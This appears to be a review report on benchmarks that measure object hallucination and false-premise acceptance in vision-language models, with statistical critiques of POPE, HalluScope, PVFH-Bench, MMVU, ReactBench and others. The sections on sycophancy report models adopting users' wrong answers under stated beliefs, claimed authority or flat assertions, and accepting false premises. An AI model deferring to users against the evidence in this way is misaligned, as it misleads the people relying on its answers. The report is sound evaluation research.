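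Mohammad and Younis used a matched control to isolate the scene's effect. They erased an object from each of 100 COCO photographs and left the things that usually accompany it. They then asked each model about the erased object and about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited image. Any general damage from the editing should affect both answers, so the difference in the model's probability of answering yes shows how much the scene adds. This difference was 21 points larger for InternVL3-14B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (95% interval: 12 to 31 points).

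To find similar questions in unedited photographs, Mohammad and Younis list for each object five companions that appear with it far more often than chance predicts. A question counts as misleading if the object is absent but at least two of its companions are present. By this definition, at most 9% of the questions in any version of POPE are misleading. POPE's adversarial sampling uses plain co-occurrence, which favours objects that are common in every kind of scene.

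Across 18 models, the ranking by error on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false "yes" answers about objects the scene suggests (rank correlation −0.15).

A rule for choosing absent objects doesn't guarantee equally hard questions across image sets. All 21 models in another comparison correctly answered about 70% of the misleading questions on COCO photographs, but only 31% of those on Open Images. The models may have seen COCO's photographs in training, though Mohammad and Younis did not test this.

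### Hard or representative questions?

The main argument for hard questions is that easy ones no longer separate the models. On POPE's random version, PaliGemma2-3B gave 10 false yes answers out of 1,500 and InternVL2.5-78B gave 12. With so few errors, chance or a few wrong labels could reverse their ranking.

Easy tests can also fail to show real improvement. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images from their search, excluding those in DASH-B. Its false-yes rate on DASH-B fell from 73.6% to 54.1%, and its hit rate rose from 86.4% to 90.0%. On POPE, however, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%.

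The argument for representative questions is that the model that does best on hard questions may be a poor choice for everyday use. Mohammad and Younis used POPE to choose one of 21 models in two ways, by overall error and by the false-yes rate on the adversarial version. They then tested both choices on other images. The table shows the average number of percentage points by which each choice trailed the best model.

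| How the model was chosen | Random objects | Mostly misleading questions, Open Images | Mostly misleading questions, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error on POPE | 1.3 | 21.2 | 13.4 |
| Lowest false-yes rate on POPE adversarial | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| At random | 4.3 | 11.1 | 8.7 |

The model with the fewest false yes answers on adversarial objects was excellent when most questions were misleading, but no better than a randomly chosen model on ordinary questions. Choosing the model with the lowest overall error had the opposite result.

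This pattern may come partly from the base rate, since the correct answer was no for 80% of the questions in the misleading sets, which favours a model that leans towards no. Adjusting for the base rate did not solve the problem. When Mohammad and Younis reweighted errors on ordinary questions to the correct share of yes and no answers and used the result to choose a model, that model still trailed the best one by 21.2 points on Open Images and 13.0 on Objects365.

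A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting separate false-yes rates for random and scene-suggested objects. Readers can then apply the formula at the start of this section with their own value of w.

The right value of w depends on who is using the model. Mohammad and Younis examined 492 human-written questions about whether an object was in a photograph and found that only 6.7% were misleading. But someone who uses a model to check that a building has its safety equipment will ask mostly about things that ought to be there. Whenever one is missing, the rest of the scene makes the wrong answer seem likely, so a test made of hard questions is also representative for that user.

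## Questions that presuppose an absent object

Someone checking a building for safety equipment could show a model a photograph and ask "Is there a fire extinguisher in this corridor?" or "Which wall is the fire extinguisher on?" If there isn't one, the right answer to the first question is no. The second question assumes there is one, so naming any wall would be wrong, and the model has to point out that the extinguisher is missing.

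The second question presupposes that there is an extinguisher. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, defines a presupposition as a condition that must hold for a question to be appropriate in its context. A neutral question such as "Is there a fire extinguisher?" doesn't assume that there is one. An explicit false claim, such as "There is a fire extinguisher in this corridor. Which wall is it on?", puts the error in a separate sentence, where a reader can easily notice and deny it. A presupposition conveys the same false information without drawing attention to it.

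Answering "no" does not always reject a question's presupposition. Loftus asked some people "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" about a film that had no school bus. Someone who answers "no" to that question hasn't said whether there was a bus.

### Loftus's experiments on eyewitnesses

In one experiment, Loftus showed 150 students a videotape of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. The tape showed no barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

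Mentioning a barn might have been enough to cause this, even without a presupposition. Loftus tested this with another 150 students, who watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed five things that weren't in the film, a second answered direct questions such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and a third answered neither. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. The share of yes answers was 29.2% after presupposing questions, 15.6% after direct ones and 8.4% in the third group. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so mentioning an object had at most a modest effect.

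The most commonly accepted false item resembled something in the film. A man had pushed the carriage, but 54% of people asked about "the woman who was pushing the carriage" later said they had seen a woman do it, compared with 26% of the group asked neither kind of question.

Loftus also tested a true presupposition. After a film in which a car ran a stop sign, 53% of the students whose first question mentioned the sign later reported seeing it, compared with 35% of the others. Presupposing an object therefore increased yes answers whether or not the object was in the film. In the terms used for POPE, both the hit rate and the false-yes rate rose, which suggests a stronger tendency to answer yes. The experiments used different films, so they can't show whether sensitivity changed as well.

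Loftus asked people a presupposing question about a film, then scored their answers to a later, neutral question, when they could no longer see the film. Tests of vision-language models use her wording but score the immediate reply to the presupposing question, with the image still available, so fading memory can't explain the models' errors.

### HaloQuest, an earlier test of false premises

Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, asked people to write questions that were related to an image but could not be answered from it. They later divided these into questions with a false premise and questions with too little context. They also used language models to help write more questions. The evaluation set has 608 questions, of which 304 have a false premise, 121 lack context and 183 are answerable but visually difficult, such as those that require counting partly hidden objects.

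Models from 2024 and earlier varied widely on questions with false premises. Human raters marked 2.3% of LLaVA-13B's answers as correct, 64.7% of GPT-4's and 80.4% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The closed models were tested only on images without people, so their scores are not strictly comparable with LLaVA's. The questions are also harder than a random sample, because annotators removed or rewrote those that strong models answered too easily.

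HaloQuest's answerable questions partly check for models that reject every premise, since such a model would get them all wrong. But they aren't matched to the false-premise questions, so a model could fail them because it counts badly rather than because it rejects true premises.

HaloQuest's answers are open-ended, so it also needed a judge. An automatic judge based on Gemini agreed with human raters on 95.3% of answers, but the disagreements still affected comparisons of the best models. Over all the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 8.0 points when human raters scored the answers and by 14.7 when the Gemini judge did.

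### HalluScope's four questions

For each image in HalluScope, Khayatan and colleagues choose an object that is present, a random absent object, and an absent object that fits the scene. To choose the third, they add up how strongly each candidate is associated with everything in the image and take the highest-scoring one that passes their check for absence.

A photograph of a baseball game, for example, contains a bat but no baseball cap. The model gets plain questions about the bat, a statue and the cap, and then the question "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" There are two subsets of about 3,000 images each, one with candidate objects from COCO's labels and the other with candidate objects from an object detector. The table gives the share of correct answers on the COCO subset.

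| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Every model does worse when the question presupposes that the plausible object is present than when it asks whether the object is there. The drop ranges from 17 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 48 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These are small open models, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems would do.

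The last two columns also differ in answer format. The plain questions require a yes or no, while the presupposing ones allow a free answer. Random guessing would get half of the plain questions right, but a guess at the logo in a presupposing question would almost always be wrong, because naming any logo implies that there is a cap. LLaVA-1.5's 54.6% on the plain questions is close to chance, so its fall to 6.3% on the presupposing ones overstates how much ability it loses.

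The scoring rules might also give models undeserved credit for short answers. According to the published prompt, the judge, GPT-5 mini, receives the model's answer and the object's name but not the question. It must decide whether the answer mentions or clearly implies the object, and treat doubtful cases as absent. If a model replied "Red" to "What colour is the chair?", it would have accepted that there was a chair without mentioning it, and the judge could count the reply as a correct rejection.

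### PVFH-Bench adds a lookalike

Wang and colleagues ask four questions about each of PVFH-Bench's 258 images. Two are plain questions, one about a visible object, such as a newspaper, and one about its absent lookalike, such as a magazine. The other two presuppose that an absent object is present. One is about the lookalike, and the other is about an object chosen using a different prompt that didn't require a resemblance.

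The presupposing questions use eight templates that ask about position or size. The examples in the table all use one template. The table gives the average accuracy of all ten models without reasoning, and of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both with and without it. The averages are this report's calculations from the published scores, except for the two five-model figures in the bottom row. Wang and colleagues' own averages of 97.4%, 77.8%, 72.8% and 43.5% also include the results with reasoning, so they count five of the models twice.

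| Question | Ten models | Five models, no reasoning | The same five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? (present) | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? (absent lookalike) | 76.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? (other absent object) | 71.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? (absent lookalike) | 45.2% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

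The models nearly always recognize the visible object. They wrongly accept the lookalike in about a quarter of the plain questions and in more than half of those that presuppose it is present. On the hardest question, results for individual models range from 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B. The comparison does not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, or Google's Gemini.

With the same question templates, asking about a lookalike instead of another absent object lowers the average score by 27 points. Asking about a lookalike with a presupposing question instead of a plain one lowers it by 31. The benchmark has no plain questions about absent objects that aren't lookalikes, so its results can't show whether presupposition lowers scores more when the object is a lookalike.

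PVFH-Bench scores free answers more strictly than HalluScope. An answer of just "lower half" counts as accepting that the magazine exists, even though it doesn't mention the magazine. Mixed answers are harder to score. Seed-2.0-Lite often answers that the object is absent and then gives the position of a visible substitute. Its score on the hardest question was 68.6% with the original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, and 54.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, which graded these answers more strictly. A person who had mistaken a newspaper for a magazine might find such an answer more useful than a plain rejection.

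### Does reasoning make models accept false premises?

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On PVFH-Bench's hardest question, this reasoning lowered the average score of five models from 60.9% to 40.2%, even though it might be expected to help by giving them more opportunity to notice that the object is missing. All five models got worse, and Qwen3.5-Plus fell furthest, from 74.8% to 36.8%.

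Wang and colleagues explain this as a kind of fixation. The question leads the model to search for the absent object, and when it finds something similar, it treats the resemblance as evidence that the object is there. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus describes the newspaper as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then works out which half of the picture the object is in without settling what it is.

The scores support part of this explanation. Reasoning slightly raised the average score on plain questions about lookalikes, so it did not generally make the models worse at telling newspapers from magazines. It lowered scores only on questions that presupposed the object, by an average of 21 points for lookalikes and 10 points for the other absent objects.

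Wang and colleagues also report that more than two-thirds of the errors on the hardest question, with reasoning, involved images for which the same model had correctly rejected the lookalike when asked plainly. This share follows almost entirely from the models' error rates. They got 59.8% of the presupposing questions wrong but only 18.8% of the plain ones, so at least 69% of the errors on the presupposing questions had to involve images for which the plain answer was right (this report's calculation). The inference that the question's wording matters is still sound.

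The other evidence for fixation is weaker. A language model classified the reasoning behind these errors and most often found that the vision-language model had treated the real object as evidence for the absent one. But a model that gives a location for a missing magazine has to base it on something in the picture, most obviously the newspaper. The classification would likely be the same if the vision-language model had assumed that the user meant the newspaper.

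An analysis of 50 pairs of responses found that attention to the real object was 17% higher per word or word fragment of the final answer when the question presupposed the lookalike. One would expect the same increase if the model were locating that object for any other reason. A better test would compare responses that accept the premise with responses that reject it, using the same question.

Another published example does not fit fixation well. Asked whether a licence plate is to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus writes that it is confident there is no licence plate. It continues, "But I have to answer the question", considers which nearby sign the user might have in mind, and answers "right". Written reasoning isn't a full record of how a model reaches its answer, but here the model had already noted that the plate was absent, so looking more carefully would not obviously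 have helped.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop comes from reasoning itself. For the two Qwen3-VL models, Wang and colleagues compared separately released "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which may differ in other ways. The other three models' scores fell by 38, 16 and 18 points. Varying the amount of reasoning in the two Seed models from minimal to high produced no consistent improvement. That is evidence against more reasoning as a remedy, but a steady decline as reasoning increased would have been stronger evidence that reasoning causes the problem.

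Reasoning may also make models more likely to answer any question that presupposes an object, even when the object is present. The fall in accuracy would then partly reflect a change in response bias, like the changes in yes rate on POPE. PVFH-Bench cannot test this because all its questions of this kind have false premises.

### Neither benchmark tests true premises

HalluScope has the same gap. Its questions cover whether the baseball bat is present, but never what colour it is. A model that answered plain questions normally but replied "That object is not in the image" to every presupposing question would score perfectly on those questions in both benchmarks, yet be useless for ordinary questions about images.

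An even cruder model, one that called every object absent, would score 75% overall on PVFH-Bench, because it would fail all the plain questions about visible objects and pass everything else. The ten real models average 72.6% without reasoning, and four of them score below 75% (this report's calculations).

For CP-Bench, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Antidote*, 2025) paired 500 questions that presuppose an absent object (false premises) with 500 that presuppose a present one (true premises). In early experiments, training a model only on false premises made it too cautious, so they added true premises to the training data as well.

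Khayatan and colleagues used both kinds of question to test their training method, which also included true premises. The table shows results for the version that gave extra weight to training examples with a clear contrast between good and bad answers.

| Model | False premises rejected, HalluScope | False premises rejected, CP-Bench | True premises accepted, CP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.9% | 0.5% | 100% |
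| LLaVA-1.5-7B after training | 84.7% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0% | 19.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after training | 82.8% | 75.0% | 69.6% |

HalluScope's presupposing questions show only the improvement. CP-Bench reports that the trained models also did not accept more than a quarter of the true premises. Some of those responses may express uncertainty, because the judge counts "I can't tell" as not accepting the object.

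Training made the models better at telling true premises from false ones, as well as more likely to reject premises. Qwen2-VL-7B's sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, and its criterion (c) moved from −1.0 to +0.1, which means it lost its strong tendency to accept premises (this report's calculations, counting acceptance of a true premise as a hit and acceptance of a false one as a false alarm).

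Even when a benchmark includes both kinds of question, a single score can mislead. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted almost every premise, and Khayatan and colleagues report an F1 of 66.8% for it on CP-Bench, which matches a calculation that counts accepting a premise as the positive answer. Wu and colleagues instead define false-premise questions as the positive class, which would give the same answers an F1 of about 1% (this report's calculation).

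*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations with three questions that describe something in the image correctly, followed by seven that repeat the same error, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models wrongly corrected only about 1% of the true descriptions. This is reassuring, but because the true descriptions always came first, the test can't show whether a model becomes too ready to correct the user once it has started doing so.

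### Sight, habit or deference

A model might accept a false premise because it fails to detect that the object is missing. It might also have learned that a question like "What colour is the chair?" is normally followed by a colour, especially when the scene makes a chair likely. Or it might detect the absence but still follow the user's premise.

Khayatan and colleagues mainly blame hallucinations about absent objects on the wording of the question and the model's learned expectations. Wu and colleagues similarly point to objects that often appear together and to training that makes models follow instructions too readily. Wang and colleagues give visual perception a larger role, since in their account the error begins with something in the image that looks like the missing object. Ma and colleagues caution that a model's failure to correct a false premise doesn't by itself show that the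 model is deferring to the user, because the model may have missed the error or understood what the user meant.

Poor vision alone can't explain the results. For at least 17% of the plausible objects in HalluScope, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly rejected the object when asked plainly but accepted it when the question presupposed it (this report's calculation). Some of the correct plain answers could be lucky guesses. Khayatan and colleagues' training experiment provides better evidence because it changed only the language part of each model. If the trained Qwen2-VL could separate true premises from false ones much better with the same vision encoder, the encoder must already have been supplying useful information that the language part did not use.

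PVFH-Bench shows that an absent object's appearance also matters. The 27-point difference between lookalikes and other absent objects is hard to attribute to question form, because both use the same templates. Some of it probably comes from models confusing the two objects, since they also accept about a quarter of the lookalikes when asked plainly.

Some failures to correct a false premise may come from a reasonable interpretation of the question. A person who sees a single newspaper and is asked "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" may assume that the speaker means the newspaper. Ma and colleagues call this cooperation and don't count it as an error in itself. In their test, models corrected 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and 15% of wrong locations. The low rate for locations could mean that models are bad at judging position, or that they leave the mistake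 uncorrected because they can still tell which object the user means.

PVFH-Bench's templates could help test this interpretation. Three of the eight mention only the absent object. The other five also name the real one, as in "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?", where "magazine" can't sensibly mean the newspaper. If models did much better on those five, misnaming would explain a good part of the errors on the other three.

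Classifying false premises more finely would help to identify which failures come from poor visual perception. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) sorts them into three main types and thirteen subtypes according to the abilities a model needs to recognize them. If a model fails only on premises that require a difficult visual judgement, poor perception is a likely cause. Failure on easy and difficult premises alike would suggest a problem with how the model handles the question.

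A habit of supplying an answer is much harder to tell apart from deference to the user. Without reasoning, the ten models accepted 28% of the false premises about other absent objects, and Gemma-3-4B accepted 81%. Resemblance is unlikely to explain most of these errors, but either habit or deference would produce them. In the licence-plate example, "I have to answer the question" could likewise reflect a duty to the user or just a tendency to choose one of the two options offered. Separating the two explanations would require varying how strongly the user insists, or whether the question allows "neither", while keeping the presupposition the same.

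## Separating presupposition from tone, pressure and answer format

Replacing "Is there a chair in the image?" with "You must tell me what colour the chair is" adds the presupposition that there is a chair, adds pressure to answer, and changes the expected answer from yes or no to a colour. If a model does worse on the new question, any of these changes could be the reason. The table starts with the neutral question and is designed to change one feature at a time.

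| Feature changed | Question | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is there a chair in the image? | |
| Premise | What colour is the chair in the image? | The expected answer is a colour, so the scoring has to change too |
| Insistence | You must tell me whether there is a chair in the image. | Few |
| User's view | I think there is a chair in the image. Is there? | The question is a little longer |
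| Length | Look carefully at the whole image, including the edges. Is there a chair? | The model may infer that there is something to find |
| Answer options | Is there a chair in the image? Choose "yes, on the left", "yes, on the right" or "no". | A guess is now a yes two times in three |
| Rule for doubt | Is there a chair in the image? If you are unsure, say yes. | The user has asked for a lower threshold |

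The premise is the hardest feature to change without changing the others. "Is the chair red?" keeps the yes/no format, but, as with Loftus's school bus question, a "no" could mean that the chair is another color or that there is no chair. A tester could compare "Is there a chair in the image, and if so, on which side?" with "Which side of the image is the chair on?" and offer "left", "right" and "there is no chair" as answers to both. But the third option weakens the presupposition because it suggests that the chair may be missing.

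### MMVU's paired questions

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, wanted to identify cases in which a model understands an image but still gets a misleading question about it wrong. Their benchmark, MMVU, has 893 pairs of handwritten questions. Each pair consists of a straightforward question and a misleading one about the same image, and every question has four options, of which one is correct. The benchmark has two main scores:

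- The misleading rate is the share of misleading questions that the model gets wrong, counting only pairs in which it gets the straightforward question right.
- Robustness accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the model gets both questions right.

GPT-4o had a misleading rate of 19.53% and a robustness accuracy of 65.06% in the 2024 results. By this report's calculation from those figures, it answered 722 straightforward questions correctly but got 141 of their misleading counterparts wrong.

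The paper's tables give 25% robustness accuracy and a 50% misleading rate for random guessing. Both values are wrong for questions with four options. A model that guesses independently has a ¼ × ¼, or 6.25%, chance of getting both questions right. Its misleading rate is 75%, because the second guess is wrong three times in four regardless of the first. The published values would be correct for questions with two options.

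The error makes weak models look worse than they are. VILA1.5-13B did much better than chance on both robustness accuracy (25.76%) and misleading rate (62.30%), but the error makes the first score look like chance and the second look worse than chance. The model answered about 68% of the straightforward questions correctly (this report's calculation).

The misleading rate can also improve while a model gets worse at straightforward questions. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on similar pairs, which lowered its misleading rate from 27.77% to 21.03% and raised its robustness accuracy from 60.58% to 63.49%. These figures imply that the number of straightforward questions it answered correctly fell from 749 to 718.

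Some of MMVU's misleading questions contain a false assumption, while others add a hypothetical change or an irrelevant description, so the overall misleading rate can't be attributed to presupposition.

### Why a misleading rate needs a re-ask control

Models sometimes give different answers to two equivalent questions. The misleading rate counts changes from right to wrong and ignores changes from wrong to right, so ordinary inconsistency always raises it.

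Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 81.25% right, about the same as GPT-4o on MMVU's straightforward questions. If a tester then asks an equally easy version of each question and the model guesses again where it doesn't know the answer, it will miss 5.8% of the questions it previously got right. Its misleading rate would therefore be 5.8%, even though nothing in the test was misleading.

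More generally, suppose that a model has the same chance of answering both versions of a question correctly. Inconsistency alone then produces a misleading rate between zero and the model's error rate. The rate is zero if the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, and it reaches the maximum if the model has the same chance of answering every question correctly. GPT-4o's error rate on the straightforward questions was 19.1%, nearly the same as its misleading rate of 19.5% (this report's calculations). The maximum is unrealistic because some questions are harder than others, but the two published scores don't show how much of the misleading rate is due to misleading wording.

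A re-ask control would settle this. The tester asks a second straightforward question with the same options, records the share of right answers that become wrong, and subtracts it from the misleading rate. Publishing the number of pairs in which the model gets only the misleading question right would also help. If misleading wording itself lowers accuracy, such pairs should be much rarer than pairs in which the model gets only the straightforward question right.

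### Does a more forceful tone cause more hallucination?

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images in which some piece of information is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without hands. They asked three open models about each image at five levels of pressure, and people judged whether the answers contained invented details. For a badge, the levels are:

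1. "Is the name clearly visible in this image?", to be answered yes or no.
2. A polite request to "attempt to transcribe the name".
3. An instruction to transcribe the name accurately.
4. A statement that the model is "required to provide" the transcription.
5. A command to provide the name immediately, without refusal or explanation.

Hallucination rose sharply between levels 1 and 2 in all three models. Level 2 replaces a neutral yes/no question with a polite, open one that presupposes there is a name to transcribe, so a harsher tone can't explain the increase.

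Levels 2 to 5 all keep that premise, so they are a better test of insistence. Hallucination did not rise steadily across them. It fell from level 2 to level 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from level 3 to level 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. The results also don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that stronger tones consistently reduce hallucination.

Hong and colleagues suggest that aggressive wording can trigger refusals that models learned in safety training. In one example, a model invents a name at levels 3 and 4, then declines at level 5, citing privacy and security risks. The scoring counts this refusal as correct, although the model never says that the name is unreadable and might also have refused to read a clear badge.

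*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 800 images and nine open models. The 200 new images show scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. Between levels 1 and 5, the hallucination rate rose from 23.12% to 41.75% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 21.38% to 37.62% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14.12% and 14.62% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B's rate rose from 1.50% at level 1 to 13.50% at level 3, then dropped to 0.12% at level 5.

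Stronger pressure therefore doesn't always increase hallucination. The increases for the two Qwen models can't be attributed to tone alone, because three-quarters of the images use the earlier study's five levels, which also change from a yes/no question to a presupposing request. The paper's averages across levels are also unreliable. InternVL2.5-8B's average is 3.42% in the text but 14.40% in a table, and only the table's figure fits the model's rates at individual levels.

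The questions about absent objects have a different problem, because the benchmark marks a model as hallucinating if it follows the prompt's instructions when in doubt. At level 4, the prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and at level 5 it tells the model to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. In the microphone example, a model answers "absent" at level 5 with a stated confidence of 95, which counts as correct even though the instruction called for "present".

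Some of the images may also be unsuitable. GPT-4o-mini checked the 800 images against the design requirements and passed 717. In the category where a person's action implies an absent object, 22 of the 100 images failed, but the published results include them all.

Every item in both studies concerns something absent or unreadable, so the tests can't show whether pressure also makes a model read more of the clocks that are readable.

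### Giving way to a user's stated view

Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to a user's stated view against the evidence. Insistence alone doesn't test for it, because a prompt like "You must answer" doesn't indicate which answer the user expects. A presupposing question implies a view without stating it, so to test sycophancy directly, researchers have to tell the model what the user believes.

In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) asked models 2,003 questions about 751 images. They asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. In one wrong hint, the user claims that there are two football players in a picture that shows three. The table gives the accuracy of four of the five models tested.

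| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 52% | 61% | 46% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 69% | 28% |

The remaining model, GPT-5, scored 73% without a hint and 81% with a correct one. Its published results for wrong hints match its results without hints in all six image categories, which is probably a copying error. According to another table in the paper, wrong hints turned 5% of its answers from right to wrong.

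Including correct hints makes the results much easier to interpret. On picture puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one. It evidently repeated whatever the user suggested. A test with only wrong hints would have shown the drop to 3% but not that the model followed correct hints just as readily.

The results with correct hints also give a rough idea of how inconsistent the models ordinarily are. Depending on the model, 2% to 6% of questions were answered correctly both without a hint and with a wrong one, but incorrectly with a correct one. Rahman and colleagues compare this to reactance, the human tendency to resist pressure. A simpler explanation is that any change in wording changes some answers. For GPT-5, these reversals occurred on 3% of questions, not far below the 5% on which a wrong hint did harm. For Janus-Pro-7B, the figures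 were 2% and 23%, so inconsistency can't explain most of the harm from wrong hints.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of pushing a model towards a wrong answer. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and questions about social stereotypes. It kept only the questions each model had answered correctly without pressure. The table shows how often the models then adopted the user's wrong answer when the question and the pressure came in one message. The averages for belief and confidence are this report's calculations.

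| What the user does | Average share of answers that changed to the user's |
|---|---|
| States the wrong answer as a fact | 57.9% |
| Claims authority | 45.1% |
| Claims that others agree | 39.8% |
| Presents the wrong answer as a belief | 30.2% |
| Expresses confidence in it | 24.0% |

A flat statement worked better than more elaborate pressure. To check whether this was due to specific wording, Islam and colleagues wrote three more versions of each prompt and tested them on a subset of the questions. The differences between kinds of pressure were about twice as large as the differences between versions of the same kind. Flat statements and claims of authority remained the two most effective, but expressed confidence was no longer clearly the weakest.

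The effect of pressure also depended on when the user applied it. When the user objected after the model had answered, the average across the five kinds of pressure rose from 40.1% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 36.9% to 10.8% for Grok 4.2.

None of the five conditions simply repeats the question, so inconsistency could explain some of the changed answers. The wrong answers provide a partial check, since a model that was merely inconsistent would sometimes pick a wrong answer other than the user's. When the pressure was in the same message, this happened in only 1.5% to 2.7% of cases, depending on the model (this report's calculation), which suggests that the user's view caused most of the changes.

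This check doesn't work for the pathology questions, which are yes/no, so the only wrong answer is the one the user gives. Without pressure, GPT-5.4-Mini got only 83 of 150 right, little better than chance, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. By the reasoning used for MMVU, merely asking again could reverse up to about 45% of them. The judges found that the model's reasoning gave way in 60% of cases when the pressure came with the question and 87% when it came afterwards. Pressure clearly had an effect, but the pathology results probably overstate it.

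### Answer format and wording in ReactBench

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, varied both wording and answer format. For one of their four tasks, they edited photographs to remove an object that people would expect, such as the wheels under a skateboard. For another, they changed a familiar attribute, such as the texture of a squirrel's fur. They then used four kinds of wording:

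- Direct questions ask whether the expected object or attribute is there.
- Common-sense questions first remind the model of what is normal, for example that skateboards typically have four wheels, and then ask what is there.
- Premise questions take the expected object or attribute for granted, for example by asking what the wheels are made of.
- Absurd-contrast questions set it beside something ridiculous, as in "are there wheels or chicken wings?"

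The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 open models tested.

| Wording | Erased object | Changed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| Common sense | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| Premise | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Absurd contrast | 31.6% | 22.5% |

Zhou and colleagues meant the common-sense reminders to mislead the models, but on both tasks the models were most accurate on questions that included them. The researchers suggest that the reminder makes models more vigilant. It may also be a clue that something is unusual, since people seldom mention what is normal otherwise.

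The low scores for absurd contrasts may have more to do with the options than with the absurdity. When a question offers wheels or chicken wings and neither is in the picture, the model has to reject both. Asking "wheels or runners?" about the same picture would help separate the two explanations.

Answer format also appeared to have a large effect. On the erased-object task, the models correctly answered 61.5% of yes/no questions, 50.4% of multiple-choice questions and 22.1% of short-answer questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that short answers are by far the hardest format, but a guess is right half the time on a yes/no question, a quarter of the time with four options and almost never on a short-answer question. The next table shows this report's correction for guessing, which subtracts the chance score from each result and divides by the largest possible gain over chance.

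| Task | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object | 23.0% | 33.9% | 22.1% |
| Changed attribute | 34.0% | 53.2% | 19.1% |
| Differences between two images | 17.8% | 52.9% | 27.5% |
| Counting | 34.4% | 36.5% | 28.4% |

After this correction, multiple choice is the easiest format on every task, and short answers are no longer always the hardest. The correction is approximate because it assumes that models choose evenly among the options when they can't answer, but many of these questions are designed to draw them toward a particular wrong answer.

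The published averages may also mix the effects of wording and format. For the erased-object task, the simple average is 44.7% across the three formats and 53.6% across the four wordings. The two averages would be the same if every wording appeared equally often in every format (this report's calculation). Small differences between wordings are therefore hard to interpret, though an uneven mix of formats is unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 38 points between common-sense and absurd-contrast questions.

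### What a difference between two templates can show

In ReactBench's erased-object task, accuracy was only two points lower on premise questions than on direct ones, while in HalluScope it was 17 to 48 points lower. ReactBench's multiple-choice questions can include an option such as "There are no wheels", which may make the false premise easier to reject. This explanation for the gap is only a guess, because the two benchmarks also use different images, models and scoring rules.

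HalluScope's drop is a reasonable estimate of the effect of asking one kind of question instead of the other, but it can't be attributed to presupposition alone because the answer format changes too.

One feature can change the effect of another, so testing each separately isn't always enough. Adding "You must answer" might cause few extra errors when the question is "Is there a chair?" but many more when it is "What colour is the chair?", which presupposes a chair. To find out, a tester needs to ask both questions with and without "You must answer". The extra effect of combining presupposition with pressure is the rise in errors that the phrase causes on the presupposing question, minus the rise it causes on the neutral one.

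Even when two templates differ in only one feature, testers must use both to ask about objects that are in the image as well as objects that are not. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a template makes the model worse at distinguishing present objects from absent ones or more likely to say yes in general.

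## Hallucination rates, coverage and abstention in free answers

When a model describes an image freely, the number of claims to check depends on what it writes. A model can therefore get a low hallucination rate by mentioning only the most obvious objects. To tell whether a model is accurate or just says little, a tester also needs to measure how much of the image the description covers.

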